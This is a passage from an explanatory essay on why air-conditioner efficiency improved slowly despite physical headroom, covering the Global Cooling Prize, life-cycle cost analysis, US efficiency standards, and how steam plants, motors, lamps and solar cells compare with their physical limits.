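A competition tested how much manufacturers could improve air conditioners. RMI, the Indian government and Mission Innovation, an alliance of governments for clean-energy research, launched the Global Cooling Prize in November 2018. It called for a home air conditioner with one-fifth of the climate impact of a standard unit, at no more than twice the installed cost. The eight finalists included teams working on evaporative and solid-state cooling, but Cooling Post's *Daikin and Gree share Global Cooling Prize* reports that both winners built on traditional vapour compression.

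*Global Cooling Prize* (Kalanki, Winslow and Campbell, 2021) describes the tests. One prototype from each team ran throughout October in an apartment block near New Delhi, alongside two baseline units. A second prototype from each team spent ten days in a laboratory that simulated a year of Indian weather, with temperatures up to 44.3 °C. The laboratory results counted for about 82% of the score, because the weather in the field was mild and the field measurements were less certain. The baseline was a fixed-speed unit with an Indian seasonal rating of 3.5, typical of what Indians bought in 2017.

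The headline result, a climate impact more than 80% lower, combines electricity use, which the organizers weighted at 80%, and the refrigerant's effect on the climate, which they weighted at 20%. The baseline used R22, which warms the climate about 1,800 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The equivalent figure is below 1 for Daikin's refrigerant and 138 for the one Gree used. Switching refrigerants alone therefore reduced the climate impact by 18 to 20 percentage points. The other 60 or so points required cutting electricity use by about 75%, so a fivefold reduction in climate impact meant a fourfold reduction in energy use. *Chilling Prospects 2022* (2022), from SEforALL, an international organization for energy access, gives the same conversion.

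The prototypes did use over 75% less electricity than the baseline, depending on the day, and over 60% less on days above 44 °C. But a fourfold saving does not mean that the refrigeration cycle became four times as efficient, because the winners also changed the task:

- Both sprayed water to cool the air around the outdoor coil in hot weather. If this brought the air down from 44 °C to 34 °C, the Carnot limit for a room at 27 °C would rise from about 18 to 43. The machines used 6 litres of water a day on average.
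- Gree's unit could switch to ventilation when the weather allowed, and a small solar panel supplied some of its electricity.
- Both sensed humidity separately from temperature. The rules required the room to stay at or below 27 °C and 60% relative humidity, and the baseline unit could meet the humidity target only by making the room colder than necessary.

Kalanki and colleagues attribute 22–24% of the saving to this last point, and another 7–9% to compressors that run efficiently at very low speed. By their preliminary estimate, standard tests would have captured only 69% of the saving. If the full saving was 75%, a standard test would show about 52%, equivalent to roughly doubling the seasonal rating from 3.5 to 7.3. Households that put up with humid air would also save less than the prototypes did in the laboratory, because they don't overcool their rooms. The published results combine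 the two winners, so readers can't work out how much the solar panel contributed.

*The Global Cooling Prize*, a separate commentary by Kalanki, Winslow and Campbell, puts the climate impact of the best technology already available in India at about 45% below the baseline. The winners thus had less than 40% of the impact of the best existing units. Their cost was two to three times the baseline, which missed the target of two times. Daikin also ran into the trade-off that the NIST researchers had described. Its refrigerant, R1234ze, works at low pressure and gives thin vapour. According to Cooling Post, the equipment therefore has to be substantially larger, which Daikin considers a major obstacle to selling it.

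A later field test found a smaller saving. In nine months of trials in Palava City, India, super-efficient prototypes used 60% less energy than a typical air conditioner (RMI, 2025), a factor of 2.5 instead of the 4 found in the earlier test near New Delhi. The two results are not directly comparable because the weather and the comparison units differed, but the later one covers nine months of real use instead of one.

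## Why did air conditioners improve slowly when physics left room?

A more efficient air conditioner costs more to buy and less to run, and at some point the extra price exceeds the savings. For a small American window unit in the 1990s, that point was an energy efficiency ratio (EER) of about 10. The Carnot limit is an EER of over 120. Many buyers chose units with an EER below 10, and governments responded with minimum standards.

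### The cheapest machine to own

The life-cycle cost of an appliance is its purchase price plus the cost of the electricity it uses over its life. Future bills are discounted, because a dollar saved in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Technical Support Document for Energy Conservation Standards for Room Air Conditioners* (1997), written for the US Department of Energy, calculates it like this:

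LCC = P + F × p × E, where F = (1/r) × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^N)

P is the purchase price, p the price of a kilowatt-hour, E the electricity used per year, r the discount rate and N the lifetime in years. With a discount rate of 6% and a lifetime of 12.5 years, F is 8.62, so saving $1 a year is worth $8.62 on the day of purchase.

The laboratory applied the formula to window units that remove less than 6,000 Btu per hour. It started with a basic model and added one improvement after another. It used an electricity price of 7.35 cents per kWh, and its annual consumption figures imply about 533 hours of use a year. The first cost column below gives its results in 1990 dollars. The second repeats the calculation with electricity at twice the price, and the third with only 100 hours of use a year. The lowest cost in each column is in bold.

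| Improvement added | EER | Price | Life-cycle cost at 7.35¢, 533 hours | At 14.7¢, 533 hours | At 7.35¢, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic model) | 8.2 | $372 | $612 | $852 | $417 |
| Better fins on both coils | 8.7 | $373 | $600 | $827 | **$415** |
| Better fan motor | 9.3 | $378 | $589 | $801 | $417 |
| Grooved refrigerant tubes | 9.7 | $383 | **$586** | $789 | $421 |
| Subcooler (extra condenser tubing) | 10.0 | $390 | $587 | **$785** | $427 |
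| Larger coils | 10.4 | $440 | $630 | $821 | $476 |
| Brushless fan motor | 10.6 | $560 | $747 | $934 | $596 |
| Variable-speed compressor | 11.7 (seasonal) | $796 | $964 | $1,132 | $828 |

The best choice is an EER of 9.7 for the average user, 10.0 if electricity costs twice as much, and 8.7 for someone who runs the unit 100 hours a year. Price and hours enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the hours has the same effect as doubling the price. The discount rate matters less here. When the laboratory tried 2% and 15%, the 9.7 model still had the lowest cost or tied for it.

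Doubling the electricity price raises the optimal energy efficiency ratio (EER) by only 3%, because the next improvement is so expensive. At an EER of 10, one more point saves about $20 of electricity over the machine's life, but the larger coils needed to gain that point cost about $133. Electricity would have to cost 51 cents per kWh for the coils to pay for themselves.

The electricity that the EER 10 model uses over its lifetime has a present value of $198 at the time of purchase. A machine that used no electricity would therefore be worth at most $198 more to its owner. The last three improvements in the table add $407 to the price and save 15% of the electricity. Because the possible savings are so small, the distance to the Carnot limit barely affects which model is worth buying.

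### What better machines cost, from the 1970s to 2026

Engineers have estimated this cost curve several times. It starts nearly flat and then bends sharply upwards, but the bend has moved over the years.

*Energy and cost analysis of room air conditioners*, an undated study by MIT's School of Chemical Engineering Practice, starts from a unit with an EER of 6.3, so it probably dates from the 1970s. A better compressor and fan motors raised the EER by 30%, which cut electricity use by 23%, and raised the price by 8%. A much larger condenser, twice as many rows of coil and spines in place of fins brought the EER to 9.8, using 35% less electricity than the original at a 40% higher price. If both prices are relative to the original unit, each further percentage point of savings cost nearly eight times as much as before.

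In the 1980s, O'Neal and Penson examined what was technically feasible, but not what it would cost. They adapted a computer model of heat pumps to window units, which, among other peculiarities, spray the water that drips off the cold coil onto the hot one. Gregory Rosenquist of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a revised version of the model in a 1996 conference paper, *Opportunities for Improving the Energy-Efficiency of Window-Type Room Air Conditioners*. Rosenquist matched the model to manufacturers' tests of four basic units to within 0.5%, then added cost data.

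He found that the most popular sizes could reach an EER of about 10 without a larger case. For units of 8,000 to 14,000 Btu per hour, raising the EER from 9.3 to 10.1 added less than 5% to the price. In the MIT study, 9.8 was already well up the steep part of the cost curve, so the EER at which cost began to rise steeply had moved from roughly 8 to roughly 10 in about two decades.

Rosenquist's estimates may make the curve look steeper than it was. He ranked the improvements by how quickly they paid for themselves, so costs had to rise along the list. Most of his cost data also came from the manufacturers' association, which had been contesting the government's proposed standards and had reason to estimate high.

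Beyond an EER of 10, the main obstacle was the size of the case. Manufacturers made three or four standard sizes and had usually filled them with as much coil as would fit. The models that reached 12.0 were mostly the smallest-capacity units sold in a given case, so they had a lot of coil relative to their cooling capacity. This probably explains why the best unit on sale stayed at 12.0 for so long. Compressor efficiency had also stalled. Sanyo had planned a rotary compressor with an EER of 12.0 by 1994, when the best on the market reached about 11. It cancelled the project because suitable materials for a more efficient motor proved too hard to develop.

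Variable-speed compressors show how far the bend can move when parts get cheaper. In Rosenquist's figures for the smallest units, a variable-speed compressor added 45% to the manufacturing cost and saved 10% of the electricity. Wang and Tian write that in China one now costs about 30% more than an ordinary compressor. Since the compressor makes up around 30% of a machine's cost, this adds roughly 9% to the total. The two estimates cover different markets and machines, but the difference is large enough to matter. By 2022, variable-speed models dominated Chinese sales.

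Wang and Tian's forecast of a 40% efficiency gain within a decade for about 10% more cost doesn't establish another flat stretch of the curve, because it combines two different comparisons. The 40% is relative to today's most popular models, while the 10% is the added cost of upgrading a model that is already well above average from an APF of 5.20 to 6.25, a gain of only 20%.

Even the 10% is hard to reconcile with their own table of marginal costs, which gives ¥85 for each 0.1 of APF between 4.5 and 5.3 and ¥105 for each 0.1 above that. At those rates, going from 5.20 to 6.25 would cost about ¥1,080 ($150). That would be 10% only if the machine cost ¥10,800, several times the usual price of a small Chinese unit. The figures agree only if the improvements become much cheaper over the decade. Wang and Tian estimate that, at 2022 costs, gains above an APF of 5.3 cost more than they are worth,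 even counting subsidies and lower carbon emissions as benefits, and they call this an "efficiency trap".

### Are buyers making a mistake?

RMI blames the slow progress on the market. Buyers compare purchase prices because lifetime costs are hard to work out, and landlords often choose the air conditioners while their tenants pay for the electricity. Manufacturers therefore compete by selling cheap models that barely meet the legal minimum for efficiency. RMI adds that a few large companies dominate the industry and that air conditioners have no rival technology to catch up with, whereas LEDs had to catch up with older lamps.

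A forecast by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives some support to the point about cheap models. The laboratory expected that, without a new standard, 71% of the smallest units sold in 1999 would be the basic model in the table, whose EER of 8.2 was just above the legal minimum of 8.0.

Perhaps these buyers don't use their air conditioners much. According to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project (ASAP), about half of the American households that own a room unit have at least two, and some of those units presumably cool guest rooms. Someone who runs the basic model for 100 hours a year pays only $2 more over its lifetime than they would with the best choice.

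But light use can't fully explain the forecast. The basic model is the cheapest to own only for people who run it less than about 25 hours a year, and hardly anyone buys an air conditioner to use it so little. At 533 hours, its owner loses $26 by passing up a $10.50 investment that returns about 40% a year.

That is an excellent return, but on a very small sum. A loss of $26 over twelve years may not justify an evening of comparing labels, so a buyer who ignores efficiency could be behaving sensibly. Ignoring it is more likely to be a mistake in hot places, where someone who runs the basic model for 1,500 hours a year loses about $100. A landlord who doesn't pay for the electricity has no reason to spend extra on efficiency, however much the tenant uses the machine.

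These calculations also assume that buyers could get the efficient models at the laboratory's estimated prices. If shops sold those models only with a remote control and other extras, or didn't stock them, buyers had a worse choice than the table suggests.

RMI's account explains why people bought units with an EER of 8 when one with an EER of 10 would have cost less in the long run. It does much less to explain why they didn't buy units with an EER of 12 or 15, because even a perfectly informed buyer would have chosen one near 10.

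The lack of a rival technology and market concentration are weaker explanations. Refrigerators had no rival technology either, yet they improved much faster than air conditioners. A refrigerator runs all year, so the same percentage saving is worth more to its owner, as the life-cycle formula predicts. Market concentration didn't stop progress in China, where the five largest firms' share rose from 68% to 78% while the APF of products rose from 4.5 to 5.3.

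### What minimum standards changed

The United States was slow to set efficiency standards. A law from the 1970s called for them, but in 1983 the Department of Energy issued "no standard" rules, which required no minimum efficiency, because it judged that the savings would be too small. A court ruled these unlawful in 1985, and in 1987 Congress wrote minimum efficiencies into law.

| In force from | Minimum for room units | Average EER of units sold |
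|---|---|---|
| January 1990 | EER 8.0 to 9.0, depending on type | 7.70 in 1985, 8.73 in 1990 |
| October 2000 | EER 9.7 to 9.8 for common sizes | 9.30 in 2000, 9.75 in 2002 |
| 2014 | CEER 11.0 for typical units under 8,000 Btu per hour | 10.18 in 2010, the last year available |
| May 2026 | 20% to 36% less energy than under the 2014 rule | – |

Average efficiency rose roughly four times as fast in the five years up to the first deadline, and in the two years after 2000, as in the decade between the two deadlines. The average also stayed close to the legal minimum. In 2005 it was 9.95, about 2% above the minimum for common sizes, as one would expect if manufacturers built most of their units to do little more than comply.

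But the average had also risen by about 2% a year from 1972 to 1985, when no federal minimum was in force. Electricity became more expensive after the oil crises of the 1970s, which would have raised the optimum, and buyers may have responded.

The timing also makes the 2000 standard look more powerful than it was. The standard mostly required people to buy what would have been cheapest for them anyway. Department of Energy analysts looked for levels that manufacturers could reach cheaply, and the minimum they arrived at is almost exactly the optimum in the table above. BuildingGreen's *DOE's New Energy Performance Standards for Room Air Conditioners* (1997) reports broad support from both industry and efficiency advocates.

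The later rules went further. CEER also counts standby power, so a unit that meets the 2014 minimum of 11.0 has an EER of at least 11.0, well above the optimum of the 1990s. The 2026 rule effectively requires variable-speed compressors in units above 8,000 Btu per hour. For smaller units, a 20% cut in energy use implies a CEER above 13, higher than the 12.0 that the best American unit reached between 1987 and 2010.

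The 2026 rule appears to be in force. ASAP lists its compliance date as 26 May 2026. The Department of Energy considered postponing some deadlines that spring, but Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Considers Delaying Two Efficiency Deadlines* (2026) named only those for commercial water heaters and household furnaces. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances* notes that federal law generally prohibits weakening a standard once it has taken effect. The department has also continued some enforcement, suing the air-conditioner maker Friedrich in March 2026 over violations of efficiency rules, according to Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*.

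The next standard is less certain because the Department of Energy has proposed making stricter rules harder to adopt (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). A new standard would have to cut energy use by at least 10% over 30 years or save at least 2 quads (quadrillion Btu), according to National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process*. Rosenquist expected the standards he analysed in 1996 to save about 0.69 quads over 32 years, roughly 6% of what room units would have used at their 1990 rate. Standards like those of 2000 might therefore have failed both tests. The proposal was still pending on 6 October, according to Lev, Hodges and Neal's *Upholding Energy Efficiency Rules If DOE Eases Enforcement* (2026).

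China introduced an energy label for room air conditioners in 2008, and a revised minimum standard took effect in 2020. The 33% efficiency gain in registered variable-speed models came between those years, but the data begin with the label, so we can't tell from them how fast efficiency was rising without it. In 2024 and 2025 the government also paid 15% to 20% of the price of appliances in the top two efficiency grades. In the life-cycle formula, this lowers P for efficient models only, which raises the optimum.

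### How to tell an economic plateau from an engineering one

Efficiency gains become more expensive near an engineering limit, so buyers usually stop paying for them before engineers run out of ways to improve the product. To tell whether a plateau comes from buyers' unwillingness to pay or from the engineering limit, one has to change the economics and see whether efficiency improves.

The most direct evidence would be sales of similar air conditioners in places with different electricity prices and hours of use. If the plateau is economic, people in hot places with expensive electricity should buy noticeably more efficient models. If the cause is engineering, the best models should be about equally efficient everywhere, whatever people are willing to pay. The comparison would have to use one test method and account for local efficiency standards, and it would work poorly where landlords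 buy the machines and tenants pay for the electricity.

Data on research spending would also help distinguish an engineering limit from an economic one. Chemists working on naphthalene kept up their effort and got less and less for it, which points to an engineering limit. A plateau during which firms hardly tried to improve efficiency would point to economics. Sanyo's cancelled compressor is weak evidence of an engineering limit, at least in that component. But one abandoned project reveals little about how much the whole industry was spending, and a public record of that spending would be more useful than another efficiency curve.

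Most of the evidence suggests that economics slowed the improvement of American window units. In 1997, government analysts could already describe and price a unit much more efficient than the average, but it was poor value for money. Variable-speed compressors then became cheaper, and efficiency rose where manufacturers adopted them. Case size is harder to classify as an economic limit, because engineers could have fitted larger coils in a bigger case, but the window restricts how big the case can be.

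The 2026 standard should help show why ratings stayed at 12.0 for so long. If small units rated above 13 sell widely at slightly higher prices, the reasons were mainly economic. If prices jump or manufacturers drop the smallest models, the compact window unit was closer to its engineering limit than the cost estimates of the 1990s implied.

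## Which technologies did come close to a physical limit, and what happened then?

Electric motors have come within a few per cent of their physical limit, so they can hardly improve further. Steam power plants, filament lamps and silicon solar cells also levelled off, but well below the physical limit for their tasks. Each ran into a limit of its design, and progress resumed when engineers changed the design.

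Physics can limit a particular design as strictly as it limits the task itself. A hot filament, for example, has to radiate most of its power as infrared. Lamps without a hot filament can avoid that constraint, but no lamp of any kind can pass the physical limit of the task.

### Steam power plants

A steam plant burns fuel to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine before a condenser turns it back into water. Entropy limits heat engines like this one, just as it limits air conditioners. A heat engine's efficiency cannot exceed 1 − Tc/Th, where Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and Tc is the temperature at which it gives off waste heat, both in kelvin.

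Several temperatures could count as Th. Gülen, in *Steam Turbine* (2021), works out the limit for each of them, with surroundings at 15 °C:

| Temperature used for Th | Highest efficiency |
|---|---|
| The flame, about 2,000 °C | 87% |
| The hottest steam, 595 °C | 67% |
| The average while water and steam take in heat, 402 °C | 57% |
| For comparison: a modern plant, after all losses | 42% |

At the flame's temperature, the theoretical limit on efficiency is 87%, but steel tubes and turbine blades can't withstand steam anywhere near that hot, which lowers the limit by 20 points. Another 10 points are lost because the boiler adds much of the heat while the water is still well below its final temperature. Only the last 15 points are lost in the boiler, turbine, pumps and other machinery.

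Yeh and Rubin (2007), in *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*, follow American coal plants through the twentieth century. The best plant converted 8% of its fuel's heat into electricity in 1900, and the best in 1960, Eddystone in Pennsylvania, converted 40%. Over the same period, the hottest steam in use rose from 260 °C to about 620 °C, which raised the Carnot limit from 46% to 68%. Hotter steam accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this fivefold improvement, and the rest came from plants going from 17% of the limit to 59%.

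In the late 1960s, boiler tubes in the hottest plants began to fatigue and corrode, and the plants stood idle more often. These plants were supercritical, meaning they ran at pressures so high that water turns smoothly into a gas-like fluid instead of boiling. American utilities had stopped building them by the early 1980s, and the efficiency of the best new plants fell back to 37–38%. Ayres (2005), in *Mass, Exergy, Efficiency in the US Economy*, estimates that the efficiency of producing and distributing American electricity was about 3% in 1900, over 30% in 1960 and about 33% ever since. He also attributes the plateau to steel, which he says fails above "1000 C", though he probably meant 1,000 °F (538 °C), a common steam temperature in ordinary plants.

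Yeh and Rubin also give causes other than steel: demand for new plants shrank, sulphur scrubbers used up some of the electricity, and fuel savings did not always repay the cost of a more efficient plant. In Europe and Japan, where coal cost more, utilities returned to supercritical plants and reached efficiencies of 42–44% in the 1990s. That contrast suggests the American plateau was economic, but American coal also contained more of the sulphur and sodium that damaged boilers, which may explain part of the difference.

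Yeh and Rubin describe the years after 1990 as a "reinvigoration". Their series covers American plants up to 1985 and plants worldwide after that, so part of the jump comes from the change of sample. In the United States the plateau never really ended. The country's most efficient coal plant, John W. Turk in Arkansas, opened in 2012 and uses 8,730 Btu per kWh, according to Gülen. That is an efficiency of 39%, no better than Eddystone's half a century earlier.

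Steam temperatures have barely risen either. In July 2026, a plant in Yuncheng, China, began running at full capacity with steam at 630 °C, which Global Times' *World’s first 630°C steam temperature demonstration unit put into operation* calls a world first. That is about 10 °C hotter than in American plants of the early 1960s. The designers expect an efficiency above 50%, but the article gives no measured value. Raising the steam temperature from 600 °C to 630 °C increases the Carnot limit by only about one percentage point, so most of the gain over older plants must come from other improvements.

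### The combined cycle

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and lets the hot gas push the blades directly. The heat doesn't have to pass through a boiler wall, and air flowing through the blades keeps them cooler than the gas around them. The gas can therefore enter the turbine at up to about 1,700 °C. It leaves at around 650 °C, still hot enough to make steam for a second turbine. Leaving out the plant's own consumption, the efficiency of this combined cycle is roughly

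η = ηG + (1 − ηG) × ηS

where ηG is the efficiency of the gas turbine and ηS the share of its waste heat that the steam side turns into electricity. Gülen puts ηS at about 38% in the best plants. With a gas turbine that reaches 43% on its own, the total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.38, or about 65%. Neither turbine comes close to that figure alone.

*Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports 60.75% efficiency for a Siemens plant in Irsching, Bavaria, up from 58.5% for the previous turbine generation. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record* gives about 61.5% for a plant completed by January 2016, and GE reports 62.22% at Bouchain in France that June. These are net figures, which subtract the electricity the plant itself uses. GE's next record, 63.08% in Japan in 2018, is a gross figure, so it can't be compared directly with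 them. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists 64.18% at Keadby in England, verified in May 2024, but doesn't state whether the figure is net or gross.

Ordinary new plants are nearly as efficient. According to POWER magazine's *GE Vernova Modernizing Türkiye’s Power Generation With Country's First H-Class Gas Turbine*, the operators of a plant that opened in May 2026 expect a net efficiency of more than 63%. In the United States, gas plants have become more efficient since 2001, partly because of combined cycles, while coal plants have become slightly less efficient (EconoTimes' *US energy agency finds gas power plants have become more efficient*).

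The efficiency figures for gas and coal plants may not be directly comparable. American coal figures count all the heat in the fuel, including what leaves the chimney in water vapour. European figures usually exclude that heat, which can make the same plant look up to 10% more efficient. If the Keadby record uses the European method, the American method would put it at about 58%, still far above Eddystone's 40%.

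This design also has a limit. In the Cambridge thesis *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, Cullen (2009) expected that plants that burn fuel would never get much above 65% efficiency. The record has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point a year since 2011, and at that pace it would reach 65% in 2027. Going far beyond that would probably require a device that doesn't burn fuel, such as a fuel cell, which converts chemical energy directly into electricity. Ayres puts the theoretical potential efficiency of very hot fuel cells at around 80%.

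The physical limit for the task is higher still. By Ayres's figures, natural gas could in principle yield 4% more work than the heat used to calculate European efficiencies. On that scale the limit is 104%, and the Keadby plant reaches 62% of that limit.

### Electric motors

A motor turns electricity into rotation. Both are forms of work, so the Carnot limit doesn't apply and the physical limit is 100%. Real motors fall short mostly because of resistance in the copper windings, the energy needed to repeatedly magnetise the iron core, and friction. A winding with resistance R that carries a current I loses I²R. Doubling the cross-section of the copper halves R, and so halves this loss, but makes the motor heavier and more expensive.

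Good historical figures are scarce, but Ayres and colleagues guessed that the motors in household air conditioners reached 85% efficiency around 2000. If they were right, even a perfect motor could do only 18% more work with the same electricity.

Larger motors have even less room to improve. Paoli and Cullen estimate that industrial motors in use are 81% to 96% efficient, the best on sale is 96.8% efficient, and the technical limit is about 98%. As with air conditioners, this limit ignores cost but assumes the machine gets no bulkier. To reach it, manufacturers would need rotors that carry no current, cores of amorphous metal, which is easier to magnetise, and smaller losses everywhere else. A motor at the limit would use about 1.2% less electricity than the best one on sale, while replacing an 81% efficient motor with that best one would save 16%.

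Some of these estimates are less precise than they look. For motors in the service sector, Paoli and Cullen list an efficiency of 96.5% for the best product and a technical limit of about 95%, but these figures can't both be right for the same motor. Very large motors can also exceed 98% efficiency, because their losses are smaller relative to their output. In 2017 the engineering company ABB measured 99.05% in a 44-megawatt motor.

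Motors are so near their physical limit that no new kind of motor can restart progress on this curve, but a factory can still save a lot of electricity in the equipment around the motor. Cullen cites an American government estimate that motor systems, including the pump or compressor, are only 45% efficient on average. If the motor is 90% efficient, the rest of the system loses half of the work it delivers. Moving water, for instance, still takes far more energy than it has to, because many pumps run at full speed against a partly closed valve. Electronics that slow the motor down would avoid much of that waste.

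### Lamps

Anything hot enough glows, and its temperature determines the colour. The radiation is strongest at a wavelength of about 2,898/T micrometres, with T in kelvin. An ordinary tungsten filament runs at about 2,800 kelvin, so its peak is at 1.03 micrometres, in the infrared. The eye sees only from about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. By the radiation law, an ideal glowing body at the filament's temperature emits 6% of its power in that range and nearly all the rest as infrared.

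A hotter filament would give more light per watt, but tungsten melts at 3,695 kelvin, and even at that temperature only about 17% of the radiation would be visible. Well below the melting point, the filament evaporates and eventually breaks. Raising a bulb's voltage by 5% gives roughly 10% more light per watt but roughly halves its life. Manufacturers had to choose a temperature at which the bulb was bright enough and lasted long enough to sell.

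Lamp efficiency is measured in lumens per watt, where the lumen weights light by how sensitive the eye is to each colour. Carbon filaments gave about 3 lumens per watt in the 1880s, and tungsten raised this to about 12 by 1920. Efficiency then barely rose. A household bulb in 1990 gave about 14 lumens per watt, well below the 50 or so that tungsten would give at its melting point.

Fluorescent tubes avoided the problem from the late 1930s by making light from an electrical discharge instead of a hot solid. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) went further. In an LED, electrons drop across a fixed energy gap in a semiconductor, and each drop can release a photon whose colour depends on the size of the gap. The semiconductor doesn't have to be hot to emit light, so hardly any power needs to go into infrared.

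The first white LEDs of the 1990s gave about 5 lumens per watt, less than the bulbs they would replace. Paoli and Cullen use 107 lumens per watt as the benchmark for 2015, and by 2021 Philips was selling a lamp that gave 210. In 2014 the manufacturer Cree had reported 303 for a single LED in the laboratory, without the electronics that a household lamp needs.

No lamp can exceed 683 lumens per watt, the figure for pure green light at the eye's most sensitive wavelength. But people want white light that shows colours properly, which also requires red and blue light, to which the eye is less sensitive. Paoli and Cullen put the ceiling for such light at 348 to 414 lumens per watt for a lamp with no losses, and 284 to 350 with realistic losses. The Philips lamp reaches 51% to 60% of the lossless ceiling.

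The efficiency limit for a task therefore depends on how one defines the task. Sodium street lamps give around 200 lumens per watt, according to Paoli and Cullen, but they make colours hard to tell apart. If people only need to see the road, the limit is higher than for a living room, where colour matters.

Most white LEDs also have their own efficiency limit. They produce blue light and use a phosphor to turn part of it into yellow and red. A yellow photon carries about 20% less energy than a blue one, and the difference becomes heat. Combining separate red, green and blue LEDs would avoid this loss, but efficient green ones are hard to make. Paoli and Cullen also mention laboratory devices that emit more light energy than the electrical energy they use. These devices absorb heat from their surroundings, as a heat pump does, but they run at a power too low to light a room.

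### Solar cells

In a solar cell, an electron needs a minimum energy, called the band gap, to break free and carry current. Photons with less energy than the gap free no electrons. A photon with more energy still frees only one, and the surplus turns into heat. Silicon has a gap of 1.12 electronvolts (eV), so a blue photon of 2.8 eV loses 60% of its energy as heat.

To see how much these two losses cost together, treat the sun as a glowing body at 6,000 kelvin. Let x be a photon's energy divided by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the sun's temperature, and let g be the band gap in the same units. The share of the sun's energy that survives is

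u = g × ∫ x²/(eˣ − 1) dx [from g to ∞] / ∫ x³/(eˣ − 1) dx [from 0 to ∞]

The upper integral counts the photons with energy above the gap, and multiplying by g counts only the gap energy from each. The lower integral is the total energy in the sunlight. A larger gap yields more energy per photon but uses fewer photons, so u peaks at 44%, where g ≈ 2.2, or 1.1 eV.

The limit that William Shockley and Hans Queisser published in 1961 includes another loss. Anything that absorbs light also emits it, so some freed electrons fall back and release their energy as light. This keeps the voltage below what the gap would suggest. An ideal cell with a gap of 1.34 eV delivers about 1.0 volt at full power. The Shockley–Queisser limit is about 33.7% for sunlight at ground level. Silicon has a further unavoidable loss, because freed electrons can pass their energy to one another, and its limit is about 29.4%.

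Bell Laboratories presented a 6% efficient silicon solar cell in 1954. The record was about 25% by 1999 and 27.8% in April 2025, held by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi. The record rose by less than 3 percentage points in those 26 years, and progress seems to be levelling off as cells approach silicon's physical limit. The 2025 record is about 95% of that limit.

The derivation assumes a single band gap, but tandem cells have two. The top cell, which has the larger gap, absorbs blue and green light and lets red and infrared through to a silicon cell underneath. If the upper gap is 1.7 eV, the blue photon of 2.8 eV loses 39% of its energy instead of 60%. Two well-chosen gaps raise the limit to about 45%.

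Tandem cells combine silicon with perovskite, a class of crystals that are cheap to deposit in thin layers. They were about 14% efficient in 2015, when silicon alone was above 25%. They reached 28% by the end of 2018, and in 2023 LONGi passed the Shockley–Queisser limit with 33.9%. It reported 34.85% in April 2025. Perovskites still degrade faster than silicon, a serious drawback in panels that should last 25 years or more.

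Cells made from more expensive semiconductors, developed mainly for satellites, had passed 33.7% years earlier. In 2022 the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany reached 47.6% by using lenses to concentrate light on a cell with four junctions, each with its own gap. The 33.7% limit assumes a single junction and unconcentrated sunlight.

Entropy again sets the physical limit for this task. Sunlight with energy E from a surface at temperature Ts carries entropy of 4E/(3Ts), which the converter must shed as heat at the temperature of its surroundings, Ta. It therefore loses at least 4Ta/(3Ts) of the energy. With Ta at 300 kelvin and Ts at 6,000 kelvin, the minimum loss is just under 7%, so the limit for fully concentrated sunlight is about 93%.

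### Theoretical and technical limits

Estimates of how much energy efficiency could still save depend heavily on which limit is used. Cullen and Allwood (2010), in *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices*, find that the world converts energy at an overall efficiency of only 11%, and that demand could fall by almost 90% if every device worked at its theoretical maximum. Paoli and Cullen find that British energy demand would fall by only 25% if every device reached its technical limit.

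The British study leaves out power plants, but the studies differ mainly in how they define efficiency. A gas boiler turns nearly all of its fuel's energy into warm water, so Paoli and Cullen see little left to gain. The same boiler does badly by Cullen and Allwood's standard, because the fuel could have done far more work than it takes to heat a room. Paoli and Cullen give both figures for a household boiler: about 100% of the energy and about 15% of the theoretical maximum. Like the electric kettle, the boiler is near the limit of its design but still far from the physical limit for the task.

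Cullen's breakdown of the world's losses fits this. Heat transfer accounts for about 41% of them, combustion for 30%, and friction for only 5%. Burning less fuel for low-temperature heat would therefore reduce losses far more than perfect bearings would.

The theoretical maximum is still higher than anyone could achieve in practice. As Ayres points out, a heat engine that approaches the Carnot limit produces less and less power, because heat flows more slowly as temperature differences shrink. In a simple model, an engine that runs for maximum power has an efficiency of 1 − √(Tc/Th). With steam at 595 °C, this is 42%, about what ordinary steam plants achieve. A plant can exceed this by giving up some power, and Gülen lists one in Denmark that reaches 47%.

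The table measures each technology against the physical limit of its task. The air conditioner is the best American window unit of 2010.

| Task | Physical limit | Best result | Share reached | What stopped progress | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning natural gas into electricity | 104% | 64.18% (2024) | 62% | Steel cannot withstand much hotter steam | A gas turbine ahead of the steam turbine |
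| Turning electricity into rotation | 100% | 96.8% in industrial sizes, over 99% in the largest | 97–99% | Hardly any losses left | Nothing in the motor; savings now come from pumps and controls |
| Making white light | 348–414 lumens per watt | 210 in a lamp on sale (2021) | 51–60% | Hot filaments radiate mostly infrared | Fluorescent tubes, then LEDs |
| Turning sunlight into electricity | 93% | 47.6% in concentrated light (2022) | 51% | One band gap suits only part of the spectrum | More junctions, concentrated light |
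| Cooling a room from 35 °C outdoors | COP of 36 | COP of 3.5 (2010) | 10% | Mostly the cost of further gains | Cheaper variable-speed compressors, at least in China |

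## How common are S-curves among technologies?

Technologies often stop improving for a decade or more, but many later start improving again. A single S-curve fits that pattern poorly because it levels off once and stays level. Nobody has counted what share of all technologies follow a single S-curve, and the larger studies are hard to combine because some track the best performance achieved and others track cost.

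S-curves are far more regular in adoption than the studies found them to be in performance or cost. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), a working paper from Oxford, covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that they spread along curves of very similar shape. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made after a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread. The sample contains only technologies that matured, so it can't show how many stall early.

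### Eleven series judged by eye

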